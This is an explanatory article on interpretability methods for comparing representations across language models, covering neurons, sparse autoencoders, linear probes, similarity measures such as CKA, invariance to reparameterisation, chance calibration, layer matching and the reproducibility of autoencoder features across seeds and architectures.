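# Comparing internal representations across neural networks with architecture-independent measures

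## Background: activations, neurons, learned features and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Its representation of a set of inputs is the activations it produces for them at a given layer and position. Researchers compare representations across networks to learn whether separately trained networks process the same material in the same way. Wilam (2026) studied this question in two language models for program code in *What, Where, and How*, and his two other single-author preprints from that year bring the total to four models. Separately trained networks do not number their activations in a shared order and often differ in size, so there is no built-in correspondence between the activations of one and those of another. Comparing them therefore requires an architecture-independent measure, one whose definition applies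 unchanged to networks that differ in width, depth or training.

### One input through a transformer layer

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of Wilam's two code models, is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It consists of a stack of layers with the same design. A tokenizer first splits an input such as `for x in range(n):` into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table gives each token a vector of 3,584 numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines the stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers.

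Each of the 28 layers adds to the total twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately. *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains that after the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The network then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

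Most of what follows concerns the MLP block. It first expands its input into a much longer vector and then compresses that vector back to the width of the stream. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, give the two widths of the 7B model as 3,584 and 18,944. Its design comes from Qwen2.5, which according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) uses an activation function named SwiGLU. Written out, the block computes

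$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad y_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,h_j .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step. The vectors $\mathbf{g}_j$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ are the learned "gate" and "up" weights of hidden unit $j$. SiLU is a smooth curve that stays near zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The number $h_j$ is the unit's activation, $a_{ij}$ is the learned weight from unit $j$ to place $i$ of the output, and $y_i$ is what the block adds to place $i$ of the stream. In order:

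```
residual stream       3,584 numbers
      |   gate and up weights, nonlinearity
hidden neurons       18,944 numbers   (h)
      |   down-projection
output coordinates    3,584 numbers   (y)
      |   addition
residual stream       3,584 numbers
```

A neuron is one of the 18,944 values in the middle of the block. An output coordinate is one of the 3,584 values that leave the block, and it is a weighted sum over all the neurons, so it can be zero even when some neurons are active. For example, if a block has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 1, and their weights into the first output coordinate are 1, 5 and −2, that coordinate is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, although two of the three neurons are active. A single active neuron will also usually shift nearly every output coordinate.

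The literature uses "neuron" for both hidden units and MLP output coordinates, which makes its neuron counts easy to misread. In *CSP-Atlas*, a study of a small eight-layer Python model, Wilam (2026) defines a neuron as one of the 2,048 dimensions of the MLP output. *What, Where, and How* also records the MLP output, so its "neurons" are output coordinates too. A later preprint, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), instead uses the hidden units of OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 6,144 in each of 24 layers, or 147,456 in all. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts hidden units. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 530,432 hidden units and 100,352 output coordinates, so its neuron count differs by a factor of more than five depending on the definition.

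Hidden neurons and output coordinates also differ in how much reason there is to interpret them individually. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so each neuron has a definite role in the computation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes these activations as having a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such step. In principle, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and keep the same network, so a single output coordinate should mean no more than any random direction. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that information in trained transformers aligns with individual coordinates more than this theory predicts. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights in training, because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. If that is right,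 the case for interpreting individual output coordinates depends partly on the training algorithm, whereas the case for interpreting hidden neurons rests on the architecture.

### Why neuron 17 has no counterpart numbered 17

Take a hidden layer of $N$ neurons in the plain form, where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, a constant $b_j$, a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the numbers 1 to $N$. Then, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it,

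$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\pi(j)}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_{j}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{j}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_{j}).$$

Both sides add up the same terms in a different order. Swapping neurons 17 and 4,000, along with their weights, therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of $M$ neurons has $M!$ equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three neurons and a number with more than 70,000 digits for 18,944 neurons. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this count for networks with the simple ReLU nonlinearity, and the same argument applies to SwiGLU. Training starts from random weights, so the ordering a network ends up with depends on chance, and a second training run of the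 same design will generally end up with a different one.

This freedom applies only to the hidden layers, not to the network's inputs and outputs. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) treats hidden neurons as having no inherent order and calls it a stronger assumption to treat input and output units the same way. The score for the token `for` means the same thing in any language model that has this token. Two models' predictions can therefore be compared directly, unlike their hidden layers.

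Layers in the same network share a numbering for their output coordinates, since coordinate 17 of layer 3 and coordinate 17 of layer 20 go into the same position in the same stream. Hidden neuron 17 of layer 3 has no such connection to hidden neuron 17 of layer 20. Between two networks, the numbering of output coordinates is as arbitrary as that of neurons.

Networks often also differ in how many layers they have and how many neurons are in each layer. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists Code Llama-7B with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 11,008 hidden units per layer. Neuron 15,000 in a layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B therefore has no counterpart in Code Llama-7B, and layers 29 to 32 of Code Llama-7B have no counterparts in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

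The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. For nonlinearities such as ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. One can rescale the "up" weights in a SwiGLU block in the same way. A neuron that peaks at 0.3 in one network may therefore have the same role as one that peaks at 30 in another, which is a problem for any method that uses a fixed threshold to decide whether a neuron is active.

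### Several meanings in one neuron

Even within one network, a neuron is a poor label for a concept because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions spaced evenly around a circle, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then has activation 1, −0.5 or −0.5 depending on which feature is present, so it responds to all three rather than representing a single one. Someone who knows the directions can still identify the feature by measuring the activations along each direction, which gives 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the two that are absent.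 The scheme fails when all three features occur together, because they cancel to zero, so it depends on features being rare enough that they seldom coincide.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has two parts. The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$ into a vector of $m$ feature activations, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The decoder $f_{\text{dec}}$ turns these back into a vector of length $n$. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the standard training objective:

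$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{x}-f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}))\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum. Because of the second term, a feature is active only where it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second, and most features stay at zero on any one input. The decoder is normally a linear map, so each feature has one fixed direction, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.

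An SAE is usually trained on activations from one place in one model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of the eight layers of a toy model. The number of features varies widely. Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of a 70-million-parameter model, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces the method from GPT-2 Small to Claude 3 Sonnet, where it yielded millions of features.

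The features often look like recognisable concepts, but the training objective measures only how faithful and sparse the reconstruction is, so any label needs its own test. Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active features carried information about the sentiment of film reviews, and 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. He describes the rest as noise or spurious correlation, but the test cannot show this, because a feature unrelated to sentiment may well carry information about something else.

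SAE features have the same numbering problem as neurons when networks are compared. They are the hidden units of a small network, so the reordering argument applies to them too, and even two SAEs trained on the same model may list their features in different orders. Their directions also lie in the activation space of one particular model. Wilam does not use SAE features in a cross-model comparison because the features of two models have no correspondence given in advance.

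### Linear probes

An SAE finds directions without being told what to look for. A linear probe starts from a named property and labelled examples. To ask whether a layer distinguishes a `for` loop from the word "for" in a comment, one collects activation vectors from both kinds of text and trains the classifier

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ is a learned weight vector of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. The probe answers yes when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is above zero. Geometrically, it lays a flat boundary through activation space with $\mathbf{w}$ at right angles to it.

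Accuracy on held-out examples measures how well such a boundary separates the two groups, and therefore whether a weighted sum of those activations can predict the property. It does not show that the network uses the property. The probe's weight vector estimates the direction in which the two groups differ, and this estimate can be much less certain than the accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 examples each. With so few examples in so many dimensions, many boundaries separate the groups, and their weight vectors can point in different directions.

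### Jaccard, cosine and rank correlation

Jaccard similarity compares two sets. It divides the number of members they share by the number of members in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one concept activates units 2, 5, 7 and 9 and another activates 5, 7 and 8, they share two of five units and $J = 0.4$. The score expected by chance depends on the set sizes. Two random sets that each contain half of a long list score about 0.33, and two that each contain a twentieth of it score about 0.03, so a Jaccard score means little without the set sizes. Both sets must also come from the same list, so neuron sets can be compared only within a single network unless someone first matches neurons across networks.

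Cosine similarity compares two vectors of equal length by the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96. Between (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, because the vectors are at right angles. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine. Reblitz-Richardson used cosines to check how reliable the probe directions were, redrawing the training examples 200 times, retraining the probes each time, and counting a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeded 0.8. The cosine is undefined between a probe from a model of width 2,048 and one from a model of width 4,096, because the two vectors have different numbers of components. But six probes in each model give a six-by-six table of cosines, and the two tables can be compared.

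Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, compares two orderings of the same items. Suppose two networks each give a score to the concepts import, while, for and print. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second 1, 3, 2, 4. With $d$ the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items, and provided there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8 .$$

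$\rho$ is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The items being ranked are concepts, so the networks do not need to share any units, and Wilam uses $\rho$ to compare code models for this reason. Because $\rho$ depends only on the order, it can equal 1 even when one network scores every concept ten times as high as the other.

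## What makes a measure independent of architecture

Wilam compares a 28-layer code model with a 32-layer one through sets of active neurons, which he can compute in the same way for any model with an MLP block. That alone does not make the results comparable. The phrase "architecture-independent" can refer to three different properties:

- Definability: the same procedure runs on both networks.
- Invariance: the score stays the same when someone changes a network's activations in a way that leaves its function alone.
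- Comparability: equal scores mean the same thing in networks of different width, depth and activation scale.

The average absolute activation of a layer, for example, can be defined for every network, but it doubles if someone doubles the activations and halves the weights that multiply them.

An architecture-independent measure must be defined for layers with different numbers of neurons. If two networks receive the same $N$ inputs, a layer from each gives a matrix $R$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. The two matrices have the same number of rows but often different numbers of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that some measures require equal numbers of columns, so researchers have to adjust the matrices before using them. Measures that use only the relations between rows don't need this adjustment.

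### Four ways to change the activations

The literature on invariance mostly concerns four kinds of change: reordering columns with a matrix $P$, applying a rotation or reflection $Q$, multiplying by a positive number $a$, and multiplying by any invertible matrix $M$.

| Change | New activations | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | $RP$ | unchanged | unchanged |
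| Rotation | $RQ$, with $Q^\top Q=I$ | unchanged | unchanged |
| Uniform scaling | $aR$ | all multiplied by $a$ | unchanged |
| Invertible linear map | $RM$ | can change | can change |

Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection, and the first three are special cases of an invertible linear map. A measure invariant to every invertible linear map is therefore invariant to all four.

In an example with two neurons and three inputs A, B and C, a neuron is active when its absolute activation exceeds 0.5. The set of active neurons is the input's binary mask.

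| Version | Activations for A, B, C | Masks for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4) | {1}, {2}, empty |
| Doubled | (1.2, 0.2), (0.2, 1.2), (0.8, 0.8) | {1}, {2}, {1, 2} |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.354, 0.495), (−0.354, 0.495), (0, 0.566) | empty, empty, {2} |
| Second neuron × 10 | (0.6, 1), (0.1, 6), (0.4, 4) | {1, 2}, {2}, {2} |

In the original, A and B are 0.71 apart, and C is 0.36 from each. Rotation keeps all three distances and doubling keeps their ratios, so a measure based on relative distances gives the same result for the original, rotated and doubled versions. The masks differ across these versions. Input C activates no neurons in the original and both after doubling. After rotation, it is the only input that activates any neuron. Swapping the two neurons only exchanges the labels 1 and 2, so every mask and every overlap keeps its size.

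The last version uses an invertible linear map that is neither a rotation nor a uniform scaling. It changes the masks and also the geometry, since C is now at distance 2.0 from B and 3.0 from A.

### Which changes leave the function alone

Which changes are safe depends on where in the network one reads the activations. Reordering the hidden neurons of an MLP block is always safe, but rotating them generally isn't, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) finds that a block with the GELU nonlinearity allows only reordering, while ReLU and SwiGLU also allow each neuron to be scaled separately, as described earlier. The doubled version and the "× 10" version could therefore both come from networks that make exactly the same predictions as the original.

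Two ReLU networks can differ in width and still compute the same function. Theus and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU neuron's output equals the sum of the outputs of two scaled-down copies. For example, a neuron with activation 0.6 can be replaced by two neurons with activation 0.3 each, both with the original outgoing weights. The same works for SwiGLU if only the "up" weights are scaled down. The replacement doesn't change anything downstream, but a mask with a threshold of 0.5 would include the original neuron and neither of the copies.

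*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that the residual stream of a transformer that uses RMSNorm can be rotated without changing the model's output. RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its components. Rotation doesn't change this number, so rotating and then normalising gives the same vector as normalising and then rotating, and the matrices that read the stream can then undo the rotation. LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the components. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all components are equal, so LayerNorm does not allow every rotation. *SliceGPT* handles this by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices.

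Uniformly scaling an RMSNorm stream also leaves predictions unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the normalisation cancels the scaling. This matters for Wilam's comparison of code models, which thresholds output coordinates, because both the doubled and the rotated versions of those coordinates can belong to a network with the same predictions.

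Attention heads allow the most freedom to change internal vectors without changing the output. A head multiplies its input by one matrix to get "value" vectors and later by another to produce its output. Inserting any invertible matrix after the first and its inverse before the second does not change the output.

### Which invariances a measure should have

Klabunde and colleagues recommend that a measure be invariant to exactly those changes that one considers to leave the representations equivalent. A measure with too few invariances will detect differences that come from arbitrary numbering or scale, while one with too many will miss real differences. For instance, a measure that ignores reordering would be wrong for a classifier's outputs, since it would treat a network that confidently predicts "cat" as identical to one that confidently predicts "dog".

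Almost everyone accepts that a measure for hidden layers should be invariant to reordering the neurons, but invariance to rotation is more contentious. A rotation-invariant measure gives the same score whether one neuron carries a distinction or a thousand neurons each carry a little of it. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating them would destroy the meaning of the axes. Wilam also wants to identify the neurons involved so that he can switch them off and observe the effect, which a rotation-invariant score does not let him do. However, a measure that depends on the axes of the residual stream may reflect an accident of training. Anthropic found that trained streams partly align with their coordinates, but this does not show that they align in the same way in two networks.

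According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and co-authors defended invariance to every invertible linear map because a following linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and co-authors objected that these maps can affect training, and that the invariance gives absurd results when there are more neurons than inputs. Suppose one network represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles, and another represents them as (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), almost on top of each other. An invertible map takes the first pair to the second, so the measure has to score them as identical. Such a map exists between any two equally large sets of linearly independent vectors. Comparing two 3,584-dimensional streams on 1,000 prompts would therefore normally give a perfect score, whatever the networks had learned.

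Kornblith and co-authors preferred invariance to rotation, which suits the residual stream. It suits hidden neurons less well, because scaling each neuron separately is harmless there but still changes the distances, as the "× 10" version shows. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before comparing them removes this effect.

Invariance alone does not make a measure good, since a measure that gave every pair of networks a score of 1 would be invariant to everything. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) therefore tested whether measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They compared BERT language models trained from different random starts using PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, and found that layer 7 of one model was further from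 layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, did better on this test but was insensitive to large losses of information. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. The CKA difference exceeded that between two random starts only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

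### When equal scores mean different things

Two networks with nothing in common should score zero, but many measures give them a positive score that depends on their size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for CKA this chance score grows with the ratio of neurons $d$ to inputs $n$. With many neurons and few inputs, random activation vectors are nearly at right angles to one another in both networks, so their arrangements look alike. For independent Gaussian noise in two networks of equal width, a short calculation puts the usual CKA estimate at roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.78 at a width of 3,584.

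The chance level of a nearest-neighbour score does not depend on network width. For each input, the score finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each network and measures the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. With $n$ inputs, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two eight-layer networks have 64 pairs of layers, while a 28-layer and a 32-layer network have 896. The highest of 896 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 64. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with layers of pure noise, where the best CKA score was higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer ones.

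Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the inputs of the second network so that they no longer match those of the first, apply the same shuffle to all layers, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair. After many shuffles (200 in their main tests), they take the value $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ for a measure with a maximum of 1:

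$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.1, but only 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks come to represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Size therefore accounted for much of the trend in CKA but not for the trend in neighbour agreement.

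Calibration gives scores a common zero, but a score of 0.4 may not mean the same degree of similarity in every pair, and Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true scale to check against. The shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which isn't true of prompts that come in groups of fifty for the same concept. A study like Wilam's would therefore need shuffles that account for the groups.

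Activation scale is the main obstacle to comparing masks across models. Wilam applies a threshold of 0.5 to both code models, and in Qwen's late layers nearly all output coordinates pass it. His central score is the concept fraction, the share of a concept's mask that is absent when the keyword appears outside its structural role. In his earlier study of a small Python model, the mean concept fraction for grammatical constructs was three to six times that for built-in functions at low and middle thresholds, but about ten times at 0.5. So even the ratio between two scores from the same model depends on the threshold.

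Wilam's later method expresses each neuron's response in units of that neuron's ordinary spread, which cancels differences of scale between neurons. But the spread can change, as it did during the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, where it shrank, so the standardised size of the response rose for 144 of 169 constructs while the raw size fell for 148. Wilam limits his comparisons to networks of one architecture and has not yet tested the method on a second model.

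### Matching layers across networks of different depth

Comparing layers across networks requires a rule for pairing them. The rule can pair layers by number or by fraction of total depth. The choice matters when the networks differ in depth, because layer 20 is a quarter of the way through an 80-layer network but nearly two thirds of the way through a 32-layer one.

The best evidence favours matching layers by fraction of depth as a starting point. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using the nearest-neighbour score on 2,048 web texts. The most similar layers were generally at similar fractions of depth. For every pair of models, layers at similar fractions of depth were also more alike on average than other layers, and this difference held in a test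 that accounted for the resemblance between neighbouring layers.

The correspondence between layers is not strictly proportional, though. Between Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller. For the early layers of such a pair, absolute layer number is a better guide than relative depth. The pattern also depends on the inputs. When one model received English passages and the other their German translations, Wolfram and Schein found only a weak diagonal in the matrix of similarity scores. Researchers can instead pair layers by their similarity scores, but then they have to correct for having searched over many pairs.

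Wilam uses absolute layer numbers in his main comparison and fractions of total depth in an appendix. Concept fractions peak around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (roughly 61 to 68 per cent of the way through) and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (19 to 22 per cent), so the gap does not come from the choice of layer scale. The gap is surprising given Wolfram and Schein's result, but the two studies measure different things, and both findings could hold. The position of Wilam's peak may also depend on how quickly activations grow with depth in each model, since that determines where a threshold of 0.5 separates a concept from its keyword.

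The table sets the main families of measures against the three properties.

| Measure family | Definable on both networks? | Invariant to | Comparable across networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or SAE features matched by number | No, there is no shared list | None of the four changes | No |
| Concept fraction from fixed-threshold masks | Yes, with an MLP block in each | Reordering | No, it depends on activation scale |
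| Canonical correlation | Yes | All four changes | No, it becomes trivial with more neurons than inputs |
| CKA | Yes | Reordering, rotation, uniform scaling | Only above chance, after calibration for width and layer search |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Yes | Reordering, rotation, uniform scaling | Chance level does not depend on width, but layer search still needs correction |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | Yes, with a new probe for each network | All four, if training does not penalise large weights | Partly, since wider networks give the probe more weights to fit |
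| Summary scores from neurons in units of their own spread | Yes, with new checks for each model | Reordering, uniform scaling and separate scaling of each neuron | Untested across architectures |

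## Why sparse autoencoder features belong to one model, and attempts to link them

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) belong to one model's activation space and have no fixed order, so comparing two models through them requires establishing a correspondence between their features. Researchers can either match the features of two SAEs after training or train a single dictionary on both models. Both approaches are complicated by the fact that the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialization, even within a single model.

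### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for their initial weights differed. Since both dictionaries describe the same activation space, cosines between their features are meaningful. The matching had three steps:

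1. Compute the cosine between every encoder vector of the first SAE and every encoder vector of the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
2. Do the same for the decoder vectors.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

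Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had low interpretability scores, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its assigned partner in the other SAE. Someone who had trained only that other SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no such feature.

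The seed effect limits any comparison between models. Separately trained SAEs for two models with identical representations could share as few as 30 per cent of their features. A feature that appears in only one model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

How much features overlap across seeds depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those that allow more features to be active at once, and more overlap after longer training. They also found less overlap in TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero, than in the older type, which uses a ReLU nonlinearity and a penalty on the sum of activations. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of features reappeared across seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries of the older type.

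In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, the features of one SAE reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95. About 52 per cent of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model and dictionary size differed, and the matching rule ignored the encoder vectors.

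The stable features were also active more often, on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average against 0.18 per cent for the unstable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Automatically generated explanations more often described unstable features as responding to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation. So a concept that is important to the model's predictions is more likely to reappear than the overall percentages suggest.

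Geometry explains part of the instability. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which lies in a plane of its activation space. One SAE might describe the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other SAE, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The SAEs therefore share no features under the 0.7 rule, although they describe the same plane equally well.

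Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from different seeds occupied largely the same subspace, which had fewer effective dimensions than the subspace of the stable features. They also built an artificial case in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

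### More consistent dictionaries

The older ReLU type of SAE has fewer unstable features but captures less of the variance in the activations. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3 per cent of its features were unstable, and it captured 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. With longer training, the unstable share of TopK features levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

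Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard SAE, but getting a consistent dictionary for one layer this way requires training many SAEs.

Other researchers have changed the SAE itself. A standard encoder computes all feature activations in a single pass. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced it with a separate optimisation for each activation vector, which searches for the best sparse combination of features. In four vision and language settings, this improved agreement across seeds by 17.6 per cent for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent for feature activations, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to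 the way a standard SAE learns its encoder and decoder separately. It reports that a training method that aligns the two improves agreement across seeds on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model.

Results like these are hard to compare because "consistency" has several definitions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average cosine between each feature and its nearest counterpart, the share of features whose cosine with that counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. If every feature had a cosine of 0.69 with its nearest counterpart, the first score would be 0.69 and the other two would be zero.

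None of this work links two models by itself, since even a perfectly reproducible SAE describes only one of them.

### Pairing features after training

Features of different models can be compared by when they are active. One runs the same text through both models and records the activation of each feature at each token. If $u_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ in model A and $v_j$ that of feature $j$ in model B, their Pearson correlation is

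$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i-\bar u_i)(v_j-\bar v_j)\right]}{\sigma(u_i)\,\sigma(v_j)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, bars mark each feature's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Each feature in A is then paired with the feature in B that has the highest correlation with it. The method needs no shared activation space, and doubling all of a feature's activations makes no difference. It does need the same tokens in both models, which in practice usually means a shared tokenizer.

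The correlation between two features can be high even when only one of them is active on some inputs. If one feature has activations 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 on five tokens and another has 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, their correlation is 0.94, although only the first is active on the last token.

Researchers first used this approach on neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as counterparts in the other models. Most neurons had no close match even though the models shared an architecture.

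SAE features match across models much better than individual neurons do. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, and recorded the activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they took the highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer. These correlations averaged 0.681, compared with 0.291 for the same search over individual neurons.

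The study's most useful contribution is a set of reference comparisons that separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model.

| What differs from the original Pythia and its SAEs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.806 |
| Language model's training seed | 0.725 |
| Architecture (Mamba instead of Pythia) | 0.681 |
| Random SAE with matching size and sparsity | Below 0.196 with 99 per cent probability |

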